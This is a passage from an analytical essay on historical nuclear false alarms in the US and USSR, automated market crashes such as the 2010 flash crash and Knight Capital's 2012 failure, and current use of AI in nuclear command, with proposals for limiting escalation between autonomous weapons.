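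NORAD's own screens stayed clear throughout because they received the data by another route, so NORAD could tell the others that it saw no attack. But Hart and Goldwater found that NORAD also had no way to see what its computers were sending out.

In June, officers at every command post decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts had different numbers. Independent sensor data settled the matter in both cases, but the November simulation had been much harder to dismiss on sight than the incoherent attack displayed in June.

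Response procedures continued for a while anyway. The emergency command plane near Washington taxied into position before an officer told it to hold, according to a fact sheet from the National Security Archive. The Pentagon duty officer then convened a threat assessment conference, which Hart and Goldwater describe as a way of ending the incident and making sure everyone knew there was no threat. Under standard procedure, however, such a conference also required the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for takeoff. People followed this procedure much as a machine would have, and the plane took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack. It stayed up for several hours.

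NORAD kept running the same equipment to find the fault, and on 6 June it produced the same false warning. Bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD had by then installed an automatic check to block false data, but the check didn't stop the warning. The GAO lists another threat assessment conference for this alarm. Brown's memo and *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House document written the same day, both record a lower-level conference, and they are probably right.

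Later repairs combined better automation with more human checking. NORAD replaced the zero-filled attack warnings with ordinary test messages, so a broken chip could no longer turn a line check into an attack warning. It added error-checking software and a screen showing what it was transmitting. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. The command posts also opened a permanent voice line.

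Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their warning systems and respond with their own, starting a chain reaction. An unnamed defense official could not rule it out, and said he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. There is no sign that any of the 1979 and 1980 alarms provoked a Soviet alert. They therefore provide evidence about errors inside one country's system, but little about the feedback that Schelling worried about.

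### Brzezinski's night call

The most famous story from these years concerns Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Robert Gates, later a defense secretary, retold it in his memoirs. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that about 250 Soviet missiles had been launched, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to retaliate. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

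The National Security Archive's 2012 collection and Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) date this call to 9 November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980 in a nearly identical passage. UPI (2019) reports that the November alarm itself began at 3 a.m., a detail that may come from the story of the call.

June 1980 fits Gates's account better than November does. The June alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington. The screen in Nebraska showed 200 missiles and then 2,020 more, which is close to the numbers Gates gives, whereas the November display showed 1,400. Odom also wrote that he had monitored the June conference call and found it "eerie". The main detail pointing to November is Gates's remark that someone had put exercise tapes into the computer. But Gates was repeating a story he had heard from Brzezinski, and he could easily have attached the better-known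 explanation to the wrong alarm.

If the June date is right, the call to Brzezinski is more troubling than the conduct of the command posts that night. Officers at the posts had the sensor data and doubted the attack within minutes, while Brzezinski, who would have advised the president, had only a rising count of incoming missiles relayed by telephone. For several minutes he seems to have believed in an attack that the officers already thought was false. Sending the warning faster would have made this worse unless the officers' doubts were sent with it.

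### What the American counts measure

People often quote NORAD's figures as totals of false alarms, but they are counts of telephone conferences. Hart and Goldwater published these:

| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conference | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conference on a possible threat | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conference | 2 | 2 |
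| Missile attack conference | 0 | 0 |

These figures do not count raw indications, a lower level that includes anything a sensor picks up that resembles a missile. Every routine conference followed either a real sensor detection or a change in NORAD's sensor setup. Errors in computers and communications equipment were a separate problem. NORAD kept no record of them before June 1980, but its spokesmen guessed that they happened two or three times a year.

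Routine conferences rose from about four a day in 1979 to about twelve a day in early 1980, while conferences on possible threats rose from about one and a half a week to between two and three. More Soviet launches, more sensitive equipment or more sensor adjustments could explain the rise, so it does not show that the warning system became three times less reliable. Anyone who estimates the probability of war from these counts has to choose which row to use.

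The type of conference is also a poor guide to how serious an alarm was. On 28 May 1980 a screen showed more than 2,000 missiles, but no alert followed. On 6 June bomber crews started their engines, but the incident went no higher than a display conference. On 3 June an officer convened a threat assessment conference largely to close a false alarm. The threat assessment conference of March 1980 concerned real Soviet missiles, while one in June 1978 resulted from a computer error in a radar. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, thought an attack very unlikely from the start, because that radar would have been among the last to detect one.

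The alarm of 3 October 1979 may have come closer to escalating than its place in the table suggests. One West Coast radar reported a submarine-launched missile with "high confidence". Odom, who was telephoned at four that morning, records in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that the Pentagon duty officer should technically have convened a higher conference, which would have included Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The duty officer considered doing so but held off because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Software that applied the rule as written would have convened the conference. Odom noted that he could also have put the president on the line instantly, but that the data were too uncertain to support any decision.

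The cause was still unclear two days later, when Odom (1979) wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that a falling space object had come to look less probable, partly because the software was supposed to distinguish such objects from missiles. Officials later attributed the warning to a falling rocket body, which would mean the software had failed to make that distinction.

In 1985, five years after the repairs, the GAO told Congress that the false reports had "not stopped" and that NORAD's computers still processed data differently from those of other commands. Bruce Blair also found that failures continued after 1980, although they no longer triggered alerts.

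### How the Soviet Union planned to launch

The Soviet record is thinner, with almost no documents on accidents, so *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) relies mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, is nonetheless fairly confident that the most serious incidents have come to light.

Understanding these incidents requires knowing the Soviet launch procedure. In peacetime, Soviet missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. An alarm would go to the General Staff, the central military headquarters, whose duty officer would set up a conference call among the leaders. Podvig believes the call had to include the head of the Communist Party, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would send a "preliminary command", which switched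 on the channels that could carry a launch order but did not itself order a launch.

The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, which normally meant detecting nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. The leaders would decide whether to retaliate only after that, and they might have chosen not to respond to a single explosion. The preliminary command also gave a reserve command post limited authority to act through Perimeter, a backup system, if the leadership was dead.

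Geography was one reason for this caution. The Soviet Union had no radars far beyond its borders, so its leaders would have had very little time to act on a warning, and satellites would not have given them much more. Soviet planners instead relied on enough missiles surviving an attack. Under the assumptions in one document, only about 15% of the mobile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

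In the early 1980s the Soviet Union moved toward what it called launching from under attack, which meant launching after the first enemy warheads had exploded but while others were still arriving. The American version has a confusingly similar name but requires no explosions. A false alarm cannot produce a nuclear explosion, so under the Soviet procedure a computer error could start the process but not complete it.

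Podvig says the Soviet Union was technically able to launch on warning alone, and Russia still is. Russia's published 2020 nuclear doctrine listed reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies among the conditions for using nuclear weapons, and the 2024 version added a massive attack by aircraft and other weapons. Podvig suspects that the wording is meant partly to keep enemies uncertain and that the underlying procedure has changed little. If he is wrong, the main protection against the alarms described below has weakened.

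### Petrov and the alarm of September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more. The system had entered service nine months earlier. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at its command center south of Moscow. His crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. But the visual picture from the satellites did not confirm a launch, and Petrov reported the alarm as false. An investigating commission reportedly concluded that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

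In the standard account, Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Relations between the superpowers were extremely tense that autumn, and many versions of the story suggest that the warning would have gone to the leadership if he had not held it back.

Podvig thinks the danger was "somewhat exaggerated". In his reconstruction, the computers had apparently sent the alarm up to the General Staff before Petrov gave his assessment, so he was not the only barrier. Such alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and Podvig finds no evidence that officers there were preparing to treat this one as real. If they had, they could have obtained at most a preliminary command, and the wait for explosions would have begun.

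The argument about procedure is convincing. Podvig's claim about what the General Staff was thinking is weaker, because a lack of evidence means less when almost no documents are available. A preliminary command that autumn would have been dangerous in itself, since it would have removed the physical barrier to a launch and left frightened leaders waiting for explosions. Petrov quickly gave his superiors a correct judgment when a wrong one could have done real harm, though he probably did not save the world single-handedly.

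His reasons matter for automation. By his own account, he doubted that the United States would attack without warning or begin with only a handful of missiles. He also knew that the system was new and prone to false alarms. The equipment check had found no fault, so more automatic self-testing might only have made the alarm more convincing. A second kind of sensor would have helped more. Programmers could also have added a rule that a first strike with only a few missiles is unlikely, but someone would have had to think of it beforehand.

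### Training data, a stray order and a Norwegian rocket

The Soviet Union had false alarms similar to the one in November 1979. On 13 January 1978 a senior party official visited a radar site in the Far East. Without telling headquarters, the unit's commander ran the combat computer in training mode to show the official how it worked. The training data depicted a Chinese missile attack. The alarm reached every higher command center, including the General Staff, and the early warning army's command center canceled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979 a warning computer processed an American missile's path that operators used for calibration as if it were a real launch. Neither error activated the launch procedure.

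Modest automation could have prevented both false alarms. A computer that labeled training data and blocked its transmission would have removed an error that operators made on both sides of the Cold War.

In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent the command centers of the Soviet missile forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. Of about thirty centers, only one, in charge of a single division, obeyed. The others recognized the order as a mistake and ignored it. This is the clearest case in the record in which more automation would have done harm. If machines had carried out the order, all the centers would have gone on alert, and US intelligence might have noticed. But officers so ready to disregard an order might also have disregarded a genuine one, which would worry a Soviet general.

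The best-known Russian alarm since the Cold War came on 25 January 1995, when scientists launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It flew toward the North Pole and rose to about 1,500 kilometers, within view of a Russian warning radar. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators. The rocket was also much bigger than any previously launched from the site.

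President Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal that connects Russian leaders to the command system. In the usual account, Russian nuclear forces also spent several minutes on high alert. Podvig doubts that Yeltsin used the suitcase. No disinterested source has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals that day, and there is some evidence that aides demonstrated one to Yeltsin the day after. Even if he did use the suitcase that day, there is no account of him issuing the preliminary command.

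The radar had detected a real rocket, so better detection software might not have prevented the alarm. Its operators needed to receive Norway's notice of the launch. An automatic link would deliver such notices to warning centers cheaply, though operators would need to guard against an enemy using a false notice to disguise an attack.

### Safeguards or luck

Brown concluded from the false alarm of November 1979 that the warning system was fundamentally sound, because people had caught the error before it could spread dangerously. Hart and Goldwater judged that the United States had not been at all close to nuclear war in June 1980. The GAO, however, wrote in 1981 that the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis, and four years later it told Congress that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These views are partly compatible, since a false alarm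 can endanger relations between two countries without bringing either close to launching weapons.

A deeper disagreement is about what a caught error proves. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems are bound to have serious accidents eventually, because their parts interact in ways nobody foresees and too quickly for people to intervene. He called these "normal accidents". Scott Sagan of Stanford University applied the idea to nuclear weapons in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan argued that officials blamed a cheap chip or a careless individual when the design of the command system was at fault. He also thought the alarms could have gone worse in other circumstances, such as during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test.

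The record offers considerable support for Sagan's account of the causes. Several errors came from work intended to make the system safer or more reliable. NORAD was testing its computers in November 1979 and a new radar in March 1980. In June, messages sent to check the lines carried the false warnings, and the second alarm occurred while NORAD was looking for the cause of the first. Each repair dealt with the latest failure, but the next one happened in a different way.

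His suggestion about a Soviet missile test is also plausible. The Soviet launches of March 1980 came less than three months before the chip failed. If the two events had coincided, officers would have seen real launches on their sensors and hundreds of additional, false missiles on NORAD's display. Given enough time, they could probably still have told the real missiles from the false ones.

The system's defenders have the stronger argument about how far the errors progressed. None of the American alarms led to a missile attack conference, and no Soviet alarm is known to have led to a preliminary command. This was largely by design. The Americans had separate sensors that sent data directly to several command posts, and the Soviet procedure required explosions. Perrow's theory applies best where nobody has time to check, and both countries had left some time for checking, though the Americans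 had less when the supposed missiles came from submarines.

These alarms were resolved partly through luck. The faulty chip produced absurd numbers, the false attack of 1983 was implausibly small, and the duty officer in October 1979 chose to wait. All the alarms also came when neither government was expecting an attack within hours. Podvig stresses that Soviet officers assumed a nuclear war would follow a long crisis, so they could dismiss a warning that came without one. In a severe crisis, the same assumption would make a false warning more believable. The safeguards worked well against occasional errors in peacetime, which is a much easier test than the severe crises they exist for.

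One of those safeguards, the operators' distrust of their own warning system, was not part of its design. Soviet operators knew that the system was unreliable, and Podvig thinks this made them, and probably their leaders, unwilling to take irreversible steps on the basis of its warnings. Petrov's doubts about a new satellite system are the best-known example. A more reliable system would produce fewer false alarms, but officers would also be more likely to believe the ones that remained. Suppose, for illustration, that a poor system produces ten serious false alarms a year and that commanders have a 1 in 1,000 chance of believing each one. If a better system produces only one a year, but commanders have a 1 in 50 chance of believing it, the danger from false alarms doubles.

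Officers who come to distrust warnings may ignore a real one. After the June alarms, Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false warnings have that effect.

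## What crashes in automated markets show

Financial markets offer better evidence of how rival machines react to each other than the Cold War false alarms do. Competing firms write trading programs in secret, the programs respond to one another in fractions of a second, and exchanges record every trade. People who worry about a flash war therefore often cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Accounts differ on how long it lasted, but in the US regulators' timeline, 36 minutes passed between the start of the selling and the recovery.

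### The crash of 6 May 2010

The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Each contract was worth a little over $50,000 and traded only on one electronic exchange, run by CME Group. The two market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the day in a joint report. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's timeline and adds an analysis of every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before.

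At 2:32 p.m. in New York, on a day when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This rule keeps the seller a small part of the market, but it also ties the speed of selling to the amount of trading, which can rise because traders are alarmed or are passing the same contracts around. If trading doubles from 20,000 contracts a minute to 40,000, such a program raises its sales in the next minute from 1,800 to 3,600, even if no new buyer has appeared.

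High-frequency traders were among the first to buy. They use programs to buy and sell all day and try to hold very little at any moment. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 such accounts among more than 15,000, and these 16 had made up about a third of all trading on the previous three days. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and a larger group of slower intermediaries never held more than 1,500, so neither group could absorb an order for 75,000. The high-frequency traders soon began to sell what they had bought, often to each other, which added to the trading volume without adding lasting buyers. In an earlier version of the paper, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that the high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse.

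Other traders spread the fall to the stock market through a trade that normally keeps the price of E-minis in line with the prices of the shares in the index. E-minis had become cheap compared with those shares, so these traders bought E-minis and sold the shares, or funds that hold them.

By 2:45 the fund had sold about 35,000 contracts and few buyers remained. High-frequency traders then quickly sold about 2,000 contracts, and the price fell further. Slower intermediaries kept their contracts. At 2:45:28, outstanding buy orders totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day.

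At that moment the exchange's software stopped all E-mini trading for five seconds. This safeguard, called Stop Logic, acts when a chain of automatic orders would push the price outside a preset band, which for the E-mini was six index points in either direction. During the pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades go through. The market then reopens with the same kind of auction it holds each morning. Trading restarted at 2:45:33, prices steadied, and by 3:08 the E-mini had nearly regained its earlier level.

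CME Group (2010) credits the pause with giving traders time to supply the missing orders. The company was praising its own product, but the timing supports its claim. The fund still had more than half its contracts to sell when the pause began, so the selling had not run out.

But the pause covered only the futures, and many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. Some shares lost almost all their value and others rose more than a thousandfold, according to *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018). Exchanges canceled some of these trades later that day.

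The high-frequency programs behaved normally during the crash, which is the most useful finding for the military debate. Kirilenko and colleagues measured, second by second, how these traders' holdings moved with the price, and found the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before it. A regulator who had examined one of these programs on 5 May would have seen how it would behave on 6 May, and would probably have approved it. The danger came from the combination of a large seller, traders with small limits and a link to another market, so testing each program separately would not have revealed it.

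That conclusion fits the fund's own program less well. A careful reviewer who knew nothing about the other programs could have questioned the choice to sell billions of dollars of anything "without regard to price or time." The slower intermediaries also changed their behavior during the crash, so the same test would not have predicted what they did.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the broker Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its own software. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had copied new code to only seven of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The eighth still held an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched it on. That program split a customer's order into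 many small ones and was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that stopped it and had not retested it.

When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders continuously. It turned 212 small customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks over 45 minutes.

Knight had several chances to catch this. Before the market opened, its computers sent staff 97 e-mails that named the old program, but nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed such messages as alerts. An account with a $2 million limit began filling with unwanted shares, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. Its engineers then tried removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which switched on the old program there too. They had no written procedure for when to disconnect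 from the market.

Knight's failure, often mentioned alongside the flash crash, involved little interaction between firms. Knight made up more than half the trading in 37 stocks whose prices moved by over 10%, but the disturbance did not become a general crash. A second technician checking the servers could have prevented the failure. The military parallel is a single malfunctioning weapon, which might start a flash war but would not explain how it escalated.

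Knight is more instructive about human control. Its staff had 45 minutes, more than twice the longest time Marsh allowed for a president to decide how to respond to a missile attack. They could see that something was wrong, but they made it worse because they did not understand the fault. In the flash crash, thirteen minutes passed between the first sale and the pause, so someone at the fund could have stopped the program if they had realized what it was doing. A person who can intervene is therefore a weaker safeguard than they may seem, unless they also know what is happening or have a simple rule to follow.

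Knight had earlier made a mistake similar to the one behind NORAD's November 1979 alarm, on a smaller scale. In October 2011 it left test data from a weekend drill in a live trading system and lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC criticized the firm for responding only with changes meant to prevent "the exact problem at hand", and NORAD's repairs followed much the same pattern.

### Price spikes faster than people

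If trading programs often trigger one another, there should be many small crashes as well as a few large ones. The physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues found 18,520 sudden price movements between 2006 and 2011, according to *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash*. The usual definition of a "mini flash crash" is a price move of at least 0.8% in one direction, without a reversal, within 1.5 seconds. Johnson and colleagues proposed that markets enter an "all-machine phase" at these speeds, in which programs react to one another before any person can intervene. If they are right, runaway exchanges between machines are routine, which would be the closest thing to direct evidence for the flash war theory.

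Braun and colleagues tested the idea on S&P 500 stock data from 2007 and 2008 and found 5,529 mini flash crashes. They reasoned that programs reacting to each other would move the price in many small steps, whereas one big order would move it in a single jump. In nearly 60% of the crashes, one order moved the price by at least 0.5%. In 40 to 45%, one order alone moved it by the 0.8% that the definition requires. A person could have placed such an order, so feedback between machines isn't needed to explain most mini flash crashes.

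Their data recorded times only to the nearest second, a real weakness in a study of events that can last milliseconds. The result also leaves a large minority of cases in which programs may have driven each other. But it does mean that the 18,520 events should not all be cited as examples of machine escalation.

Liquidity, meaning how many orders are waiting to trade near the current price, seems to matter more. Goldman Sachs stock had 124 mini flash crashes in 2008, while Apple had nine. Braun and colleagues found many empty price levels among the waiting orders for Goldman and few for Apple. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, compared several years of US data and also found that liquidity plays the dominant role. Guhr worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent.

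Most of these events also stayed small. In 91% of the seconds in which Braun and colleagues found an event, they found only one. About a quarter of the price moves had almost reversed after one more trade, though roughly 30% had recovered by less than a fifth many trades later. Fast machines in a market with plenty of buyers apparently produce many brief disturbances that don't grow into larger ones.

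But the buyers tend to leave when trouble is most likely. In April 2025, during the turmoil over US tariffs, the number of E-mini orders near the current price fell by about 90%, according to Global Trading's *S&P500 futures liquidity declined 90% at height of tariff turmoil*. There was no flash crash. CME Group's *Reassessing liquidity beyond order book depth* argues that the market coped well, since a $59 million trade moved the price about half as much as a $33 million trade had in March 2020. CME Group has an interest in saying so, but its figures suggest that a thin market can keep working. The military counterpart of liquidity is the slack that lets a force absorb a loss without having to respond, such as spare satellites or distance from the enemy. A crisis would probably use up that slack, much as the tariff turmoil reduced liquidity.

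### Where the comparison with war fails

Markets have a stabilizing force that war lacks. When a share falls far below its value, people can make money by buying it, and their buying pushes the price back up. That is why a five-second pause in trading was enough to stop the fall in 2010. When an army loses its radars, its enemy has no similar reason to help it recover, and may see a reason to attack harder. Governments usually want to avoid a large war, which is also a stabilizing force, but people need time to talk before it can take effect.

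Altmann and Sauer are also right that nobody can suspend a battle for both sides. Stop Logic was easy to obey because no trader could gain by trading through the pause. Even so, shares kept trading while futures were paused. A clash between two armed forces could involve drones, satellites and computer networks at the same time, and a ceasefire in one might not stop the fighting in the others.

Exchanges cancelled some trades after the 2010 flash crash, but a government that sinks a ship can't undo the sinking, even if it apologizes or pays compensation.

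The most serious difference may be in information. Kirilenko and colleagues could study every account's trades, down to the second. After a drone clash, each government would have its own logs and would strongly suspect that the other's were false. Even complete records did not settle the argument about the 2010 crash. The data firm Nanex argues that the fund only posted offers and waited for buyers, while other researchers found that half its orders were of a kind that executes immediately. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* reports that the official inquiry into a similar crash in US government bonds in October 2014 found no "clear, single cause". Economists could not agree after months with all the data, so a government with a few hours and half the data probably could not establish who started a battle.

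Markets also produce millions of trades a day, so firms can learn how their programs behave among rivals' programs. Hostile forces rarely meet, and when they do, each side has reasons to hide how its weapons would act. Each side also wants the other's machines to fail. Traders sometimes manipulate markets, but that is illegal, whereas deceiving the enemy's sensors is a normal part of war.

Binding rules protect markets less than they appear to. The SEC had adopted a rule on this kind of risk in November 2010, and Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm complied. An armed force with a serious testing program might well do better than Knight, even without a regulator.

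Other differences make runaway escalation less likely in war than in markets. Most weapons are too slow for a war to run at the speed of a market. Trading programs don't need approval for each trade, but many weapons still need a person's permission to fire, and nuclear weapons need a leader's order. The high-frequency traders made the crash worse when they reached the limits on their holdings and had to sell, whereas a swarm that runs out of ammunition stops shooting.

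The comparison therefore supports the early part of the flash war argument much better than the later part. It shows that programs from rival owners can together cause large losses that no owner wanted, and that a link between two markets can spread the damage. It provides no evidence that a government would respond to such losses with a nuclear alert, because no trading program had to assess whether the other side was about to destroy it. It also can't be used to estimate the probability of a flash war. A market can remain useful with a dozen small crashes a day, but armed clashes between nuclear powers would be intolerable at that rate.

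### A circuit breaker for weapons

A state could adopt the simplest military equivalent of Stop Logic on its own, by programming its weapons to stop after a set number of shots and wait for a person to approve more. Knight lacked a working limit of this kind, and one connected to its $2 million account would probably have saved the firm most of its money.

An enemy who discovers the limit can provoke the weapons until they stop, then attack. It would be safer to limit how far the fighting can spread. A swarm could keep shooting at whatever is attacking it, but would need a person's approval to pursue the attackers back to where they came from, strike a new type of target, or attack or interfere with a radar or satellite. The local battle might still go badly, but it would be less likely to reach systems that also serve nuclear forces, where the danger is greatest according to the theory.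 A commander would lose some opportunities under such a limit, but a state could adopt it immediately and without having to trust the enemy.

Relying on a human supervisor to switch the system off is less promising, at least without a rule about when to do it. The SEC concluded that Knight's engineers needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. A broker can safely disconnect a system before looking for the fault, but a commander under attack often can't, so a military rule would have to specify in advance which losses are worth accepting.

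A joint pause would be closest to what happened in 2010. Two governments could agree beforehand that, on a signal from either, both would cease fire for a fixed time. Each side could see almost immediately whether the other had complied, without inspecting any code, which is an advantage that most arms control for software lacks.

Choosing the length of the pause is difficult. Five seconds gave traders time to notice a bargain. But according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a financial trade press report, members of an official advisory committee thought five seconds could be too short if major news broke. Governments would need hours to find out what had happened and speak to each other. A pause of several hours helps whichever side most needs to reload or move its forces, so the winning side has a reason to refuse it. A side that expects a pause has a reason to attack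 before it starts. The signal to pause may also never arrive if jamming has cut communications.

An agreement on incidents between autonomous systems is more modest and more likely to happen. Horowitz and Scharre proposed one modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union told their captains to avoid collisions and not to simulate attacks on each other's ships. A version for drones could set minimum distances, require warning of exercises and give the two armed forces a direct line for explaining malfunctions. States would not have to give up any weapons, which removes the main obstacle to the broader limits that Altmann and Sauer considered.

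Such an agreement would mostly prevent first shots in peacetime and early in a crisis, because neither side would keep its distance once a war had begun. The flash crash also suggests a limit to what rules for individual machines can do, since the high-frequency programs broke no rule and still made the fall worse. The two armed forces would have to test some encounters jointly, with unarmed drones if necessary, to learn whether machines that each follow the agreement also behave safely together. The agreement would help least with cyber operations, which can move fastest, because states seldom admit to carrying them out and could hardly use a shared telephone line to explain one that had gone wrong.

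## Automation now in nuclear command and in recent wars

How much the lessons of NORAD's computers and the flash crash apply today depends on what armed forces have automated. US commanders testify to Congress about this and the Pentagon announces some of its projects, while North Korea and Israel publish almost nothing. As far as outsiders can tell, no machine can order a nuclear launch on its own. But the United States, at least, is bringing AI into the work of collecting and interpreting the information a president would act on.

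### The United States

Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judged in June that the Pentagon's work on AI for nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" to AI for planning, intelligence analysis, other operations and office work. Their one example of nuclear work that is going ahead is using AI to protect command networks from hackers.

Strategic Command describes its use of AI in stronger terms. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes Strategic Command's commander, Richard Correll, telling Congress in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Correll was describing software that helps people analyze large streams of data, which could be anything from maintenance records to missile tracks. He also tied the software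 to a Pentagon campaign for an "AI-first" workforce, so he had a reason to sound enthusiastic.

Missile warning matters most for the risk of inadvertent war. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the existing system as semi-automated, with people still interpreting the sensor data. Two projects would give software more of that work. In 2024 Northrop Grumman, a defense contractor, was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to identify missiles by their speed, shape and altitude. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with technology companies, announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

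Software like Northrop's could have helped in October 1979, when a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. It would have done little in November 1979 or June 1980, when the sensors were working but NORAD's computers generated false warnings of missiles.

Combining the data can also make errors harder to catch. Officers caught the 1980 errors by comparing screens that drew on separate data. If software merges everything into one assessment and officers look only at that, one error can mislead all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst and a duty officer each miss one false warning in 100. If they check separate data and make their mistakes independently, they both miss only one in 10,000. If both rely on the same AI summary and the summary contains the error, they may both miss nearly one in 100. Keeping the raw feeds on separate screens and requiring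 someone to read them would be a fairly inexpensive remedy.

Kimball also worries about software that would offer a president a menu of nuclear and conventional strikes when little time remained. He says advocates of AI want this, so it is more a warning about the future than a description of current equipment. In October 2024 Correll's predecessor did say that AI could help integrate conventional and nuclear capabilities. Kimball objects that shared software would let a mistake in setting up a conventional system affect a nuclear one.

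*AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026 by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risk, takes a more alarmed view. It reports that AI is already entering nuclear work in intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support, and that armed forces use similar tools in the wars in Ukraine and Iran. Its best point is that the people who build advanced AI mostly do not understand nuclear operations and many nuclear officers do not understand advanced AI, so neither group may know where the weak points are. It recommends regular independent reviews of how an accidental or unauthorized launch could happen.

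Even the United States keeps secret whether AI output already appears on a duty officer's screen, how often such software is wrong, and whether an officer must check its output against the sensors before convening a conference.

### The other nuclear powers

Peter W. Singer, a political scientist who studies new weapons, cites in AI Frontiers a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the Chinese military had published. None of them concerned nuclear decisions. In Singer's account, Chinese planners want AI to guide rapid attacks, coordinate drone swarms and combine data from units on land, at sea, in the air and in space. The requests are decent evidence of the military's priorities but weaker evidence that it has no secret projects to use AI in nuclear decisions, because an armed force is unlikely to advertise its most sensitive nuclear work.

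Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Association, 2026) states that the United States, China and Russia are racing to bring AI into nuclear command. Little public evidence supports the claim about Russia and China. Russia's Poseidon torpedo would reportedly steer itself, but people would still have to launch it.

Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have published next to nothing about AI in their nuclear warning or planning. Britain's 2022 defense AI strategy promised human political control "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which neither rules out such use nor confirms it. Israel does not even acknowledge having nuclear weapons.

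A 2022 North Korean law provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's command system. This probably means that officers would carry out a prearranged plan, since nothing public suggests that North Korea has the sensors or software for a machine to launch the strike. Still, North Korea has not promised human control, and its government has thought about how to retaliate without its leader.

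### Perimeter

The best-known system for retaliating without leaders is Perimeter, a Soviet system from the 1980s. Its purpose was to get a launch order to the surviving missiles after an American strike had killed the leadership or cut its communications. According to Podvig, special command missiles would deliver the order to individual silos, bypassing every headquarters in between.

A reserve command post could use Perimeter only if the leaders had already sent the preliminary command. The post then had to confirm that nuclear explosions had occurred and that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone.

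Podvig thinks Perimeter never worked as popular accounts of the "Dead Hand" describe, with a computer that would launch by itself once these conditions were met. Soviet documents show that planners discussed an automatic mode in the 1980s. They would have switched it on during a period of threat and told the adversary, presumably to discourage a strike on the leadership. The idea did not win enough support among Soviet leaders, and according to the same documents, the command system never operated in that mode. Someone in the chain of command would have had to assess the situation before ordering a launch, though it is unknown how much freedom the reserve post's officers had.

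Documents are better evidence about Soviet nuclear command than most of what survives, but they do not show what Russia has done since. The head of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but its current settings are secret.

An automatic Perimeter would have been harder to trigger by mistake than its nickname suggests. A false missile warning alone could not have triggered it, because the system also required nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership. Perimeter may even have made it easier for leaders to wait, since a leader who expects retaliation to follow his death has less need to launch on a doubtful warning. The worst case would have been a crisis in which the leaders had already sent the preliminary command, a single nuclear weapon went off, and communications with Moscow failed. Each of these events is unlikely, but a severe crisis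 would make all of them more likely at the same time.

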